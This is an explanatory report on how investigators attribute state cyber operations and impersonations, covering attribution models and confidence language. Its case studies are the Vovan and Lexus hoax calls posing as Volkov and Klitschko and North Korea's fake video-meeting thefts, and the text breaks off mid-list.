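# Attributing State Cyber Operations When AI Impersonation Is Possible

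## What an attribution has to establish

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose behalf, with a stated degree of confidence. This is harder for operations on computer networks than for physical attacks, because operators carry no visible identification and can work through other people's machines. Software that generates a real person's face or voice adds another difficulty, because a minister on a video call may now be an impostor, who could be anyone from a prankster to a foreign intelligence service.

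An attack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018 shows how investigators can be misled, although it involved no faked faces. Malicious software that researchers named Olympic Destroyer took the Games' website offline for a time, preventing some people from printing their tickets, and cut reporters' Wi-Fi, SBS reported in *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. Researchers at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security firm, at first blamed North Korea because a fingerprint in the software exactly matched the work of North Korean hackers, but the attackers had forged the fingerprint.

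In Pyeongchang, everybody knew that an attack had taken place. When someone reports a fake official, investigators don't yet know whether one has. They have to establish whether there was an impersonation, whether synthetic media was used, who operated it, and whether a state directed it.

Suppose that a man who looks and sounds like a country's defence minister appears on a video call and asks a foreign colleague about troop numbers. The real minister's staff then show that he was on a plane at the time. This establishes that someone impersonated him, but not how. The impersonator may have used a deepfake, which is audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. They may instead have played a genuine recording of the minister as if it were live, or hired an actor and blamed a bad connection. Detectors and watermarks help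 only with the question of method. A detector is software that estimates how likely a recording is to be AI-generated, and a watermark is a hidden signal that some AI generators put in their output.

Proof that an AI model generated the minister's face would not identify the caller, since fraudsters and spies can use the same software. Identifying the caller would not show that a state was behind him. The operator carries out the operation, and the sponsor is the state that orders, funds or directs it. A man arrested with the phone used for the call could be an intelligence officer, a contractor, or a criminal who meant to sell whatever he learned. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and argues that the kind a decision-maker needs depends on the decision-maker's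 purpose. Blocking further calls requires identifying only the account, while a prosecutor needs to identify a person and a foreign minister considering sanctions needs to identify the sponsor. Lin adds that every kind involves some factual uncertainty, but that naming the responsible party also raises legal and political questions.

### Kinds of evidence, and who holds them

Most investigations start with technical traces: the malware or video file itself, log entries, email addresses, and the operation's infrastructure (its domains, servers and accounts). The victim holds some of these, and the companies that host the servers and accounts hold the rest. What investigators can find therefore depends a good deal on how the operators got their equipment. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that a rented server can lead investigators to registration details and logs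 at the provider, whereas the owner of a hijacked computer may never have noticed anything.

Operators also have habits, which show only over time. When US prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese army with hacking in 2014, they noted that the hackers had set their control servers to go inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that fitted business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake, and say much the same of language. Kaspersky's researchers found Spanish slang and Spanish computer settings in the espionage software Careto, but a careful forger could have planted both. Analysts still use these clues, mostly to back up other evidence. Security firms are well placed to see these habits because they monitor many customers. They sort intrusions into threat groups, each of which they judge to be one actor's work, but their methods differ,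 so two firms' versions of the same group can differ in size and name.

Investigators can sometimes trace an intrusion to a person, and through that person to an employer. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started from the handle "cpyy", which appeared in several intrusions. He used registration records to match it to a real man, then found a folder marked "office" in the man's online photo album. Buildings and military hats in the pictures led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Each of these links was weak on its own, and analysts at the rival firms FireEye and Kaspersky told Rid and Buchanan that they were more sceptical of research into online personas.

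Investigators can also trace money. Many cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger in which anyone can follow a payment from wallet to wallet, but the name behind a wallet is usually in an exchange's customer records, which investigators can get only through a court order or a cooperative company. Seized phones, laptops and servers can hold chats, templates and instructions, which makes them some of the best evidence about both operator and sponsor. Only a police force with jurisdiction, or with help from a friendly government, can seize them. Investigators have combined seizures with infrastructure tracing against the North Korean crews that stage fake video meetings. Leaked documents are rarer and depend on luck. In February 2024, somebody posted internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on a public website, which let outsiders read about its government clients.

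States hold almost all intercepted communications and human sources. Rid and Buchanan use the analysts' word "aperture" for the range of sources an investigation can draw on, and illustrate it with Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. The forensic data alone overwhelmed the FBI. A Defense Department team then added intercepts, human sources and past satellite or aerial pictures of suspect buildings, to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Using this combined evidence, the investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

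Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) ranks public claims of attribution from most to least authoritative: a court finding of guilt, a grand jury indictment, an official statement, a security firm's attribution, press reports from unnamed officials, and the victim's own suspicions. Firms rank below official sources because they usually lack signals intelligence and mostly name a group they track instead of a country. Yet firms often publish more of their evidence. Rid and Buchanan found the 2014 indictment less detailed on the forensics than a report on the same Chinese unit that the firm Mandiant had published fifteen months earlier. So the party with the best view of the sponsor often publishes the least evidence, and outsiders cannot check its claim in the time available.

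### Two working methods

Analysts need a procedure for working out who was responsible for an intrusion from the traces it left. Intrusion specialists commonly use the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) set out for the US Department of Defense in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*. The model's basic unit is the event, in which an adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. For each event, the analyst fills in these four corners of the diamond, along with details such as the time and the result, and assigns a confidence value to every entry. Most corners start out empty, the adversary's almost always, and the analyst uses the empty corners to decide where to look next.

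The analyst then moves from corner to corner, which the trade calls pivoting. In the example that Caltagirone and colleagues give:

1. A victim discovers malware on its network.
2. Analysts take the malware apart and find the domain name from which it receives orders.
3. They look up the domain and get the internet address of the machine behind it.
4. They search the victim's firewall logs for that address and find more infected computers.
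5. They check who registered the address, which may point to the adversary.

The last step is the fragile one because adversaries lie on registration forms, as the three analysts concede, although an adversary who repeats the same lie creates a persona that investigators can follow. The analysts also split the adversary into an operator and a "customer", the party that stands to benefit, who may be the same person. An investigator with several events on file links them into a thread, labels each link as observed or hypothesised, and compares threads to see whether one actor is behind them.

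The model applies easily to a fake call. The deceived official is the victim, the cloned voice or replayed recording is the capability, and the phone number or chat account is the infrastructure. Evidence of AI use concerns the capability, and may describe it completely without revealing anything about the adversary.

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model, named mainly for the questions it consists of, is broader and looser. On the technical level, analysts ask how the intruders got in, what they looked for, which servers and code they reused, and what mistakes they made. On the operational level, analysts use these findings to work out what the attack was, setting up competing hypotheses and asking, for instance, what preparation it must have required. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, needed testing on centrifuges of the same type, which ruled out nearly everyone but a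 few governments. On the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who is responsible and why, assess the damage, and challenge the draft conclusion, if necessary by having a second team repeat the whole analysis. The final part is telling the public, which can produce new evidence because exposed operators react. The people behind Careto, for example, shut the operation down within an hour after Kaspersky published its report on it.

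The order is not fixed, since an intelligence service may learn of an operation from a source before any technician sees a trace, and so know the sponsor before it knows the method. But certainty generally falls as the questions move from method to sponsor and motive. Investigators can establish from a log file how an intruder got in, but working out the motive takes assumptions and judgement, and more forensic detail does not necessarily help. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example based on the 2012 sabotage that disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. If Saudi investigators had correctly traced the attack to a few Shia activists at home, prejudice might have led them to assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not fully support the link.

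Researchers disagree about how far attribution can be reduced to a method. Caltagirone and colleagues present the Diamond Model as bringing measurement and repeatability to intrusion analysis. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how a security firm scores evidence on top of that model so that confidence does not depend on one analyst's opinion. Rid and Buchanan regard attribution as partly an art and warn that the model's mathematics may suggest more precision than exists. Their concern is reasonable, because the model's inventors left each user to define the confidence value. Scores help keep judgments consistent inside one firm, but they are not probabilities that a state carried out the operation.

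### How analysts word their confidence

Intelligence services have tried to standardise the words they use for probability. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties ordinary words to ranges of probability. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) does the same with its "Probability Yardstick".

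| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
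| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The scales analysts use to express likelihood nearly agree, but one term in the middle is easy to misread. A British analyst who reports a "realistic possibility" that a state ordered a call means that it probably did not.

An attribution needs a confidence level as well as a likelihood. The confidence level (low, moderate or high) describes how good the basis for the judgement is. British analysts rate the information they have, the rigour with which they examined it, and how complicated or fast-moving the subject is. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers. A finding that follows this rule would take two sentences, such as "The foreign service probably directed the calls. Confidence in this judgement is low because it depends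 on a single source."

In cyber cases the distinction blurs, because "high confidence" describes the culprit as well as the evidence. In the definitions that the Congressional Research Service gives for attribution, high confidence means belief beyond reasonable doubt with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means clear and convincing evidence that still allows alternatives, and low confidence means that the evidence points to an actor but has significant gaps. Directive 203 never defined the levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies have applied them inconsistently. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public accusations.

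### When a state is responsible in law

"Did a state direct it?" has a legal meaning as well as an ordinary one, set out in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), explains the main ways to attribute conduct to a state. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of bodies to which it has given governmental powers. If the impostor on the phone is a serving intelligence officer on duty, proving his identity more or less settles the legal question.

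Everyone else falls under Article 8, reprinted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It attributes a private person's conduct to a state if he was "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Mačák, a specialist in the law of cyber operations, reads this as three separate tests, any one of which is enough. Courts have argued mostly about control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that paying, training and equipping the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in question. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted a looser standard of "overall control" for organised armed groups in 1999, but the International Court refused to follow it in 2007.

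This matters a good deal for an impersonation. If a ministry pays a contractor a retainer and lets him choose his own targets, an intelligence analyst would call it a sponsor, but it may well not be responsible under Article 8. A written order for a single call would change that. Technical evidence seldom reveals such orders, and Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found* describes the test as onerous for victim states.

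Governments can accuse a state without meeting the legal standard for attribution, because political attribution is discretionary. States insist on this discretion even when they invoke the law. Australia's 2020 position, which the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE reproduces, is that it will attribute unlawful cyber activity "in its sole discretion, and based on its own judgement".

### False flags and the liar's dividend

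All of this assumes that the evidence is genuine. A false flag is evidence planted to make an operation look like someone else's work, and Olympic Destroyer is still one of the clearest cases. Kaspersky's researchers first noticed that its file-wiping routine resembled one in malware from Bluenoroff, part of the North Korean group Lazarus. Both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the Bluenoroff version also renamed the file afterwards, and Kaspersky treated the resemblance as a weak link. The researchers then looked at the "Rich header", a record of the tools used to build a program, which Microsoft's software embeds in the finished file. Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to the one in the Bluenoroff samples and, as SecurityWeek reported, appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database. Together with other similarities in technique, this was enough for a preliminary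 finding that Lazarus was responsible.

On-site investigation overturned the finding. *The Olympic False Flag* describes how Kaspersky's investigators, working at a compromised facility in South Korea, found motives and methods that did not suit Lazarus and went back to check the header by hand. It did not match the rest of the code, because the malware's developers had copied it from the North Korean samples into their own program. Kaspersky published this on 8 March, about a month after the attack.

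The discovery did not identify the attackers. Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, was certain that they had planted the fingerprint but said he did not know who they were. Governments publicly attributed the attack only two and a half years later. On 19 October 2020, Britain accused Russia of cyberattacks on the Games, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites, and American prosecutors announced charges against six officers of Russia's military intelligence service.

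Kamluk told reporters, "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible" (The Japan Times, *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, 2018). Rid and Buchanan had argued four years earlier that adversaries reliably make mistakes, and the case fits their view somewhat better, because the forgers got one artefact perfect but failed to make the rest agree with it. However, discovering this took a site visit and several weeks, and a government under pressure to respond in the first days would have had only the wrong answer to act on.

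A forger may not need the deception to last. The Cipher Brief, an outlet that covers intelligence, suggested that false flags of this kind serve to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, and are not necessarily meant to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. When governments keep their proof secret, the public has to take their attributions on trust. After the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, US agencies published a technical report with malware samples but little forensic evidence for their accusation against Russia, according to the law review article *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*.

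Convincing fakes give the guilty a similar opportunity. The law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019) to describe how someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and escape accountability, because people know that such fakes exist. The effect grows as people learn about the technology. A review in Jotwell calls this a perverse consequence of public education, since teaching people to spot forgeries also prepares them to doubt real recordings. Political scientists have since tested by experiment whether voters accept the excuse. For investigators, this means that the person on the recording may be the one who raises the possibility of impersonation, and that person benefits if investigators accept it.

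## The fake Volkov and Klitschko video calls

Politicians who fall for an impostor have a reason to blame AI, because being fooled by new technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a person in disguise. In 2021 and 2022, members of parliament and mayors across Europe reported that deepfakes had tricked them on video calls. Impostors had deceived them, but the officials had little evidence that AI had generated the faces they saw, and what emerged later pointed to older methods such as make-up.

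Both series of calls lead to two Russians, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, who perform as Vovan and Lexus. They began by pranking Russian celebrities, and in 2015 they convinced Elton John that Vladimir Putin had called him to discuss LGBT rights, according to EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's project on Russian disinformation. They made most of the hoax calls collected in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2024). Proofpoint, a security firm that tracks the pair as a threat group called TA499, described their routine in March 2023 in *Don't Answer That! Russia-Aligned TA499 Beleaguers Targets with Video Call Requests*. The pair start a call seriously, letting the target talk and echoing the replies. Once the target has committed to something, they turn to antics, hoping to draw out an embarrassing remark. Then they edit the recording and post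 it online.

### A man in make-up

Leonid Volkov was chief of staff to Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who was in prison by the spring of 2021. Volkov had fled to Lithuania. The Moscow Times reported in *Notorious Russian Pranksters Foiled in Latest Hoax* (2021) that in February the two pranksters posed as him in a call with Amnesty International, which had just stopped calling Navalny a prisoner of conscience. On 16 March Rihards Kols, who chaired the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee, received a letter in Volkov's name offering to talk about political prisoners in Russia. The Latvians held the meeting a week later and suspected nothing. According to Russian Life (2021), Kols learned of the deception only when Ukrainian members of parliament wrote on social media about their own meeting with a false Volkov.

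British, Estonian, Lithuanian and Dutch politicians reported similar experiences. On 21 April the Latvian network LTV broadcast an interview with the impostor, in which "Volkov" announced that Yury Dud, a popular YouTuber, would take over as Navalny's campaign manager. Hours later, as Meduza recounts in *Hello, this is Leonid Volkov* (2021), the network withdrew the story and blamed a scammer with deepfake technology.

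The Verge's *'Deepfake' that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters* tentatively traces the AI explanation to Volkov himself. On 22 April Kols posted two pictures on Facebook, supposedly of the real and the false Volkov. Volkov reposted them and blamed Vovan and Lexus, as he had two weeks earlier over another call. This time he added that the impostor seemed to have his real face, asked how they had got it into a Zoom call, and welcomed his readers to the deepfake era. The next day Kols and his Estonian and Lithuanian counterparts said in a joint statement that somebody had used AI-generated media against politicians, organisations and journalists in four countries.

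The parliamentarians had seen a man who looked like Volkov and had learned that he was someone else. The real Volkov said AI was involved, but he was judging from a picture. Nobody had produced a technical analysis. On 25 April, the journalist Gérald Holubowicz complained that people were claiming to have seen a deepfake without offering any hard evidence (preserved by Journalism.design).

Stolyarov at first told The Guardian that he had not used a filter and would keep secret whether he had spoken to Kols. By the end of the month, he and Kuznetsov were willing to talk. Kuznetsov opened a video call with The Verge by introducing "Leonid Volkov, Russian opposition leader", who was Stolyarov. "I just had some brushes and some colors and that was enough," Stolyarov said. Camera angles also kept him from being seen too clearly. The pair had emailed and cold-called their targets from fake addresses,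 and they showed the reporter some of the correspondence. They had picked Volkov because Navalny was in the news, Stolyarov looked a little like Volkov, and few Western politicians had met Volkov and would know his face or voice.

They also said that the picture Volkov had called a fake came from a genuine video of him, and that they had used it as the profile image on their accounts. That would explain why Volkov thought it looked like his real face.

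The two men's account is much better supported than the AI explanation, though they are poor witnesses because they deceive people for a living and had an interest in looking clever. Stolyarov showed himself in costume to a reporter, the pair had already put a recording of one of the calls on YouTube, and make-up accounts for everything the politicians described. This does not rule out that software altered some of the calls, but the case for AI rested on the caller's resemblance to Volkov, and Stolyarov in costume resembled him.

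### Matching the Klitschko footage

In June 2022, the second impostor held video calls with other European mayors as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv and a former heavyweight boxing champion. The impostor looked exactly like Klitschko, whose face is among the best known in Ukraine, and make-up could not have produced that likeness. Meyer (2022) describes the calls city by city in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*.

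Michael Ludwig of Vienna did not notice that the call was fake and published a press release with photos of the conversation. José Luis Martínez-Almeida of Madrid ended the call after a few minutes, and his office complained to the police. Gergely Karácsony of Budapest hung up after what he called strange and provocative questions. At least the Spanish and Hungarian invitations came from an email address that imitated the Kyiv mayor's office.

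The call with Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, lasted longer. *Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor* (DW, 2022) quotes her spokeswoman as saying that the first 15 minutes were unremarkable. Then the caller brought up Ukrainian refugees who cheated the German benefits system, asked for help in sending men of fighting age home, and wanted advice on holding a gay pride parade in Kyiv. He had also asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, although Klitschko lived in Hamburg for years and speaks fluent German. Nobody in Berlin saw anything suspicious in the video image itself.

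Giffey's office took the quality of the picture as evidence of AI. It wrote on Twitter that nothing had suggested the caller was not a real person, and that this was apparently a deepfake. Giffey called the technology a tool of modern warfare, and Karácsony spoke of "professional deepfake technology". The reasoning was that since the face was Klitschko's but the caller was not Klitschko, a computer must have made the face. But the face could also have come from replayed footage, a genuine recording played back or re-edited to pass as a live call. North Korean crews use this trick in fake business meetings.

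Daniel Laufer, an investigative journalist, compared five published images of the fake Klitschko call with an interview that Klitschko had given in April and that was publicly available on YouTube. *Deep Fake*, an explainer from the northern Italian news site Stol.it, identifies the interviewer as the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. For each image, Laufer found a frame of the interview that matched both Klitschko's expression and the background. He also looked for smears and flicker around the outline of Klitschko's head, which image-generating software tends to leave when someone moves constantly in front of a cluttered background, as Klitschko did. He found none. Laufer asked where the AI manipulation was if all of the images were identical to the original.

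The match is strong evidence that the caller played back the interview, because a live deepfake would be unlikely to produce it. In the usual kind of live deepfake, software tracks the face of the person at the webcam and overlays another person's face on it, frame by frame. The head tilt, gaze and expression all come from the impostor at that moment, and the room behind him is normally his own. Training the software on the Gordon interview would let it reproduce Klitschko's face, but still in whatever pose the impostor took. One image might resemble an old frame by chance, but to get five that matched in pose, expression and background, he would have had to re-enact parts of the interview in a copy of the same room.

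Laufer suggested that the callers had cut the interview into snippets beforehand and strung them together during the calls, and that the mayors blamed any rough transitions on a bad connection. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science and media, agreed that the calls were not deepfakes in the usual sense. He suspected that the politicians talked about deepfakes to cover up how clumsy the trick had been.

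Stol.it agrees that the footage very probably came from the Gordon interview, but says the callers altered the lip movements in real time to match the impostor's words. This modest kind of deepfake is harder to rule out, because software that redraws only the mouth leaves the head and background unchanged. Laufer's finding that the facial expressions matched counts against it, but covers only five moments in a call of perhaps half an hour. Comparing a full recording of what the mayors saw with the interview would show which account is right.

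The Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch institute for the study of Germany, pointed out at the time that the callers may not have needed advanced technology because Giffey was listening to an interpreter. People who follow a conversation through an interpreter expect the words and lips to be out of sync, so lip-syncing matters less. The odd request to speak Russian should have been a warning, but it probably also helped to hide any mismatch.

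Human Rights Watch reported in *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) that two Russian comedians had claimed responsibility. By 7 July, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, had named them as Vovan and Lexus in *Vovan and Lexus* (2022). They are not known to have explained how they made the video, as they did with the make-up, so Laufer's reconstruction remains the best public account.

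### Whether Russia directed the calls

Many of the victims immediately blamed the Kremlin. *Deepfake Navalny Aide Targets European Lawmakers* (The Moscow Times, 2021) reports that Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the British parliament's foreign affairs committee, accused the Russian authorities of arranging the Volkov meetings to discredit Navalny's team. *Navalny aide urges politicians to wise up to Kremlin's use of deepfakes* (DutchNews, 2021) quotes Volkov telling Dutch television that the so-called pranksters were well-paid employees of the Russian government. Neither accusation included evidence that the Russian government had ordered the calls or paid the callers.

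The British government formally made the same accusation in March 2022, three months before the Klitschko calls. A man posing as Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, had tried to reach three British cabinet ministers. He got through to Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, and Priti Patel, the home secretary, but the culture secretary's office declined to connect him, according to PoliticsHome's *Downing Street Says Russian State Was Behind Hoax Calls*. On 21 March the British prime minister's spokesman said that the "Russian state was responsible" for the calls. In remarks quoted in ITV News' *Putin's Russia to blame for hoax calls targeting senior ministers* (2022), he said the calls were meant to distract from Russia's military problems in Ukraine and that such disinformation was standard Kremlin practice. He named no caller and gave no confidence level. A clip of the call with Wallace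 appeared online soon afterwards, City AM reported in *Embarrassing*.

Proofpoint came to a narrower conclusion about the same calls a year later and explained more of its reasoning. The firm had been collecting the pair's emails since early 2021. The pair habitually put a new sender address in the "to" or "cc" line of messages sent from an old one, which let analysts link each new identity to the last. This connected a domain that imitated Navalny's team, another that bore the name of the Ukrainian politician Oleksandr Merezhko, and a set of addresses that posed as Ukraine's embassy in Washington. The embassy emails used the Shmyhal persona. Because the calls to the British ministers used the same persona and similar tactics, the firm judged with high confidence that Vovan and Lexus had made them. It called the pair aligned with the Russian state but said it did not know how much official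 support they received.

The two findings are compatible. Britain may have had intercepts that identified a sponsor, or the spokesman may have inferred one from the pair's usefulness to Moscow. People without access to British intelligence could not check his claim, so they had very little confidence about the sponsor, though they had high confidence about the operators.

The circumstantial case for a sponsor has grown since. EUvsDisinfo notes that the pair got a show on the Kremlin-controlled channel NTV in 2016 and moved to state-run Channel One after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their Telegram channel raises money for supplies to Russian troops. In 2022 they also had a programme on Rutube, a video site whose owner, according to ISD, belongs largely to the state energy company Gazprom. NDTV's *Russian Pranksters Who Target Western Politicians Get State Award* (2024) reports that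 they received the Order of Friendship, a state honour, at a Kremlin ceremony in July 2024. Their targets are nearly all opponents of the Russian government. EUvsDisinfo concludes that their calls are best understood as part of the Kremlin's influence operations.

The pair have always denied this, most recently in August 2026, and say that they choose their own targets. Some of their early pranks do look like freelance work. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Gallows humour* (2024) reports that they nearly caused an international incident by pranking the Turkish president, and that Putin felt obliged to apologise to Elton John on their behalf, though it also describes them as an apparent tool of the Kremlin by 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology reports a widespread belief that Russian intelligence supplies them with phone numbers. That would be evidence that the state directs them, or at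 least helps them, but nobody has proved it, and the Volkov meetings began with letters and emails that anyone could have sent.

All of this shows that the Russian state approves of the pair's work and rewards it. Two entertainers who knew what Russian television would broadcast might well choose the same targets without instructions. Stolyarov more or less described that arrangement when he told The Guardian that they would not prank Putin because they did not want to harm their country. Airtime on state channels comes closest to sponsorship because it supports the operators, but a medal awarded in 2024 does not show that the state ordered a call in 2021. Legal responsibility requires state instructions, direction or control, and the public evidence on the Volkov and Klitschko calls is far from enough to establish any of these.

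### How the deepfake label lasted

The deepfake claim persisted after it was corrected. In late November 2026, the public monitor of AI harm run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still described the Volkov calls as the work of an "AI-generated deepfake". Its entry, *European Politicians Deceived by Deepfake Impersonating Navalny's Chief of Staff*, classifies the calls as an AI incident on the ground that an AI system made the video. The OECD states that the monitor's contents are not its official views, and it marks both the entry's summary and its reasoning as AI-generated. A language model that summarises news coverage will presumably repeat what most of the coverage said, and most of it appeared in the week before the pair gave their explanation.

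Journalists also read Proofpoint's report in opposite ways. The report says that the pair use extensive make-up and deny press reports that they used deepfake software for the Volkov disguise. SecurityWeek wrote that the firm did not believe the pair had used deepfakes. Dark Reading's *Russian Influence Duo Targets Politicians, CEOs* said that they probably had, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Records High-Profile Individuals on Camera* described deepfake use as a suspicion. The AI Incident Database, another public collection of AI failures and harms, holds a copy of the SecurityWeek article, although that article reports Proofpoint's view that no deepfake was involved.

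The pair did nothing to discourage the confusion, and named the series in which Stolyarov appears as Volkov the "Deepfake Show". The deepfake label also affected opinion about who was behind the pair. A 2023 AFP article, which the South African site Briefly published as *Russia calling?*, includes the argument that sophisticated methods, "like using deep fake or lookalikes", are a further clue that someone outside is helping. But a lookalike in make-up and an interview taken from YouTube are weak evidence of a state's resources.

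By 2026 the pair were using AI for research. They told RIA Novosti, in *Пранкеры Вован и Лексус рассказали, как ищут героев розыгрышей* (2026), that it often helps them gather material on a target and that they double-check its output. Their disguises had changed less. In November 2026 Stolyarov explained on Russian television how they had fooled several Ukrainian ministers, as Telyashev (2026) reports in *Лексус рассказал, как украинцы попались на розыгрыше с арабским шейхом*. They had found suitable robes, dressed a set, and invented a rich Arab family that wanted to give Ukraine money. The supposed sheikhs ate pork during the call, which by Stolyarov's account did not trouble the ministers.

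## North Korea's fake video meetings

The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), a notice of 12 November to the cryptocurrency industry and open-source software maintainers, reports that North Korean state-sponsored hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months by appearing on video calls as people their targets knew. The hackers secretly recorded earlier victims through their webcams and played the videos to the victims' friends and colleagues, a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer. In November 2026, the FBI seized over 900 of these videos from the hackers. In the Klitschko case, by contrast, a journalist had to match five published images with an old interview to show that the impersonation was probably replayed footage.

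The fake video meetings left investigators with more evidence than most impersonations do. Security firms examined infected computers, the FBI interviewed victims and took over the hackers' cloud infrastructure, and the US government blamed North Korea. Outsiders can follow fairly well how investigators linked the attacks to one another, but they have to take much of the attribution to North Korea on trust.

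### How one victim leads to the next

The hackers begin with someone whose computer they have already infected. They take over that person's account on a service such as Telegram, LinkedIn, Slack or Discord, read the old conversations, and write to the person's contacts to suggest a video call. They usually give an ordinary reason, such as catching up or talking about an investment. If a contact accepts, the meeting link leads to a convincing copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams that runs on the hackers' server.

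In the fake meeting, the contact sees the friend's face, often alongside several other participants. In most cases, the faces are recordings. The hackers then send a chat message in the friend's name, saying that something is wrong with the contact's sound and offering a fix. The fix is malware that gives the hackers access to the contact's cryptocurrency, accounts and address book. They also record the contact's webcam during the meeting, so they can use the contact's face to deceive the contact's own friends.

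Very little of this needs advanced technology. The supposed sound fault gives the friend a reason to type, so the hackers don't need the friend's voice or matching lip movements. Otto (2026) reports in *US seizes North Korean hacking infrastructure, $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency* that the hackers filmed their victims waiting for a call to begin. People waiting quietly at a webcam look much like people listening, so the footage suits a fake meeting. The extra participants add pressure because the contact seems to be the only person in the meeting with a problem.

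In several cases the hackers waited months, sometimes more than a year, between infecting a computer and stealing from it, so that the balance in the victim's wallet could grow. The delay probably makes the thefts harder to investigate, since a person who finds an empty wallet may not connect the theft to a failed video call months earlier.

Some targets are not wealthy but control software that other people use. According to the FBI, the hackers lured the maintainer of an important JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting earlier in 2026, and the maintainer recognised at least one of the participants. Otto writes that the hackers then used the maintainer's access to create malicious code that could have reached users alongside the legitimate version, and links the episode to the compromise of Axios, a very popular library. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig,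 2026) reports that an FBI official would not discuss the incident on a press call, saying only that the news media had covered it widely. The FBI knew of several other attempts on software maintainers, including some who work in the programming language Rust.

### Linking the attacks to one another

The figure of $400 million depends on treating many separate thefts as one operation. The scheme helps investigators link them, because each invitation comes from an earlier victim's account and each recorded face belongs to an earlier victim. The FBI told reporters that it had interviewed many of the victims but had not been able to identify the first. That person could be especially informative, because the hackers had no earlier victim to impersonate and must have made the approach in some other way.

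Domains give a weaker link, at least for outsiders. The hackers registered many web addresses that imitate those of Zoom and Teams. The FBI's notice contains two examples, and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, published another from a case of its own. The three addresses are different, and their shared style proves little because any fraudster can imitate Zoom. Two attacks are much more likely to have the same operator if they run on the same server or use domains from the same registration account. Investigators who hold the hackers' infrastructure can look for such overlaps across the whole campaign, while everyone else has to rely on published addresses.

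Malware can connect a new attack to an older one even when the domains are new. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes a Mandiant case that began when an employee of a financial technology company received a Telegram message from a cryptocurrency executive's account. The executive had warned contacts on another social network that somebody had hijacked the account, but Mandiant could not reach the executive to confirm this. After some friendly conversation, the sender invited the employee to a 30-minute meeting, which was a fake Zoom call with the familiar sound problem.

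The victim's Mac had no security product that records what programs do, and some of the malicious files had disappeared. But Apple's built-in antivirus software had logged programs that broke its rules of behaviour, with the time of each detection. Mandiant used this log to work out the order in which the hackers had installed their tools, including ones they had since deleted.

Mandiant identified seven families of malware on the machine and had seen only one of them before, a program it calls SUGARLOADER. The other six were new, so the analysts had to look for family resemblances:

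- HYPERCALL, one of the new programs, resembled SUGARLOADER, although its developers had written it in a different programming language. Both programs kept the address of their control server in a separate file, used the same cipher, and loaded further components directly into memory.
- HYPERCALL also had its encryption key written into the program, a pattern that Mandiant knew from other malware of the group it calls UNC1069.
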